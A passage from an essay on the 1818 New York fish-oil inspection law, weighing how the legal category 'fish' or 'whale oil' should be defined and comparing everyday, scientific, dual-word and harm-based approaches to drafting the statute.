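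The value of inspecting whale oil depends on how often it was watered. Suppose 20 of 100 casks of liver oil and 2 of 100 casks of whale oil are watered, with four gallons of water in each watered cask. Inspecting the liver oil costs $20 and finds 80 gallons of water. Inspecting the whale oil as well costs another $20 and finds only 8 gallons. But if fraud was common and 20 of the whale oil casks were watered, inspecting them would find 80 gallons for the same $20.

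So Taylor's doubts about "fish" may be justified for this law, though not by the argument he gives. His tests also leave out the fact that somebody has to apply the category before opening the cask. How a crew made its oil may predict water best, but an inspector on a New York wharf could not see this and would have had to take the seller's word. A dealer with foul oil could claim that it had been boiled. Marine origin is a cruder guide, but it is much harder to lie about when the oil smells of the sea and has just come off a whaleship.

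### Four ways to settle a clash

When an everyday word and a scientific one divide things differently, we can respond in at least four ways, and each has a cost.

We can keep the everyday meaning. People already know it, and they don't have to follow zoology to obey the law. But everyday meanings are often vague in borderline cases, where disputes arise, as the fourteen practical witnesses found with "fish oil". The everyday meaning can also leave people with false beliefs, such as that a whale has gills.

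We can adopt the scientific meaning instead. This gives a court experts to consult, and it is right when the law and the science have the same purpose, as when a public health rule follows doctors' definition of a disease. But if the law has a different purpose, the scientific meaning may make it cover the wrong things. Defining "fish" by zoological group would have exempted seal oil, even if it contained a lot of water.

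It would also have made the law change whenever zoologists changed their minds. A statute tied to Linnaeus's book of 1758, for example, would have exempted shark-liver oil, because he did not count sharks as fish. A statute that classified animals strictly by descent today would even treat tallow as a fish oil, because the branch that contains all fish also contains cattle.

A third possibility is to use a separate word for each category. A commenter on *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* gives the example of "carnivore", an animal that eats meat, and "carnivoran", a member of the order Carnivora. A giant panda is a carnivoran, though it lives mostly on bamboo, and a shark is a carnivore but not a carnivoran. Having both words avoids an argument over which is correct. But people have to learn both and remember the difference, and many who aren't biologists won't bother.

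Giving one word two numbered senses is easier, but it leaves more room for confusion. Davis accepted that "fish" could mean either a cold-blooded animal with gills or any animal of the sea, as dictionaries allow, and objected only when Soares seemed to want to abolish the narrower sense. People in conversation can ask which sense a speaker means, but Judd could not ask the legislature, and he owed $75 if he guessed wrong.

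This solution was easy for the oil trade because English already had the words. In 1818 the legislature could have written "fish and whale oils" or "liver oil", the term it used the next year. Both Lee and Captain Fish would have understood either term, though neither term would have shown that the legislators had chosen the right oils.

The last response is to drop the disputed word and define the offence by the harm the law is meant to prevent. The act could have penalised anyone who sold a cask as oil when more than a certain amount of it was water, whether the water came from careless manufacture, a leaking cask or fraud. A dealer could not avoid the penalty by arguing that a whale is not a fish, and a dealer who sold clean oil would owe nothing.

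But this makes the law less predictable for the people who have to obey it. Judd could know that his casks held sperm oil without opening them, but not whether they also held water. A buyer might not find the water until months later, and would then have to prove that it was there at the time of the sale. The law's purpose also can't be used to decide which casks to inspect, because an inspector would have to open every cask to find out which ones were watered.

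This is why even a legislature that cares only about water needs a category such as "whale oil" or "liver oil". The category stands in for something nobody can see yet, and it should be easy to recognise in advance and reasonably good at predicting the harm. If it predicts poorly, some clean casks will be inspected and some foul ones missed, but dealers will at least know which casks must be inspected.

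For New York in 1818, the least burdensome course was probably to list the oils by name in the law and then check the list. Inspectors on a fixed salary could have recorded the water they found in a sample of each kind for one season. The legislature could then have added or removed oils. Dealers would have had to read each new list, but that would have been easier than guessing how a jury would classify whales.
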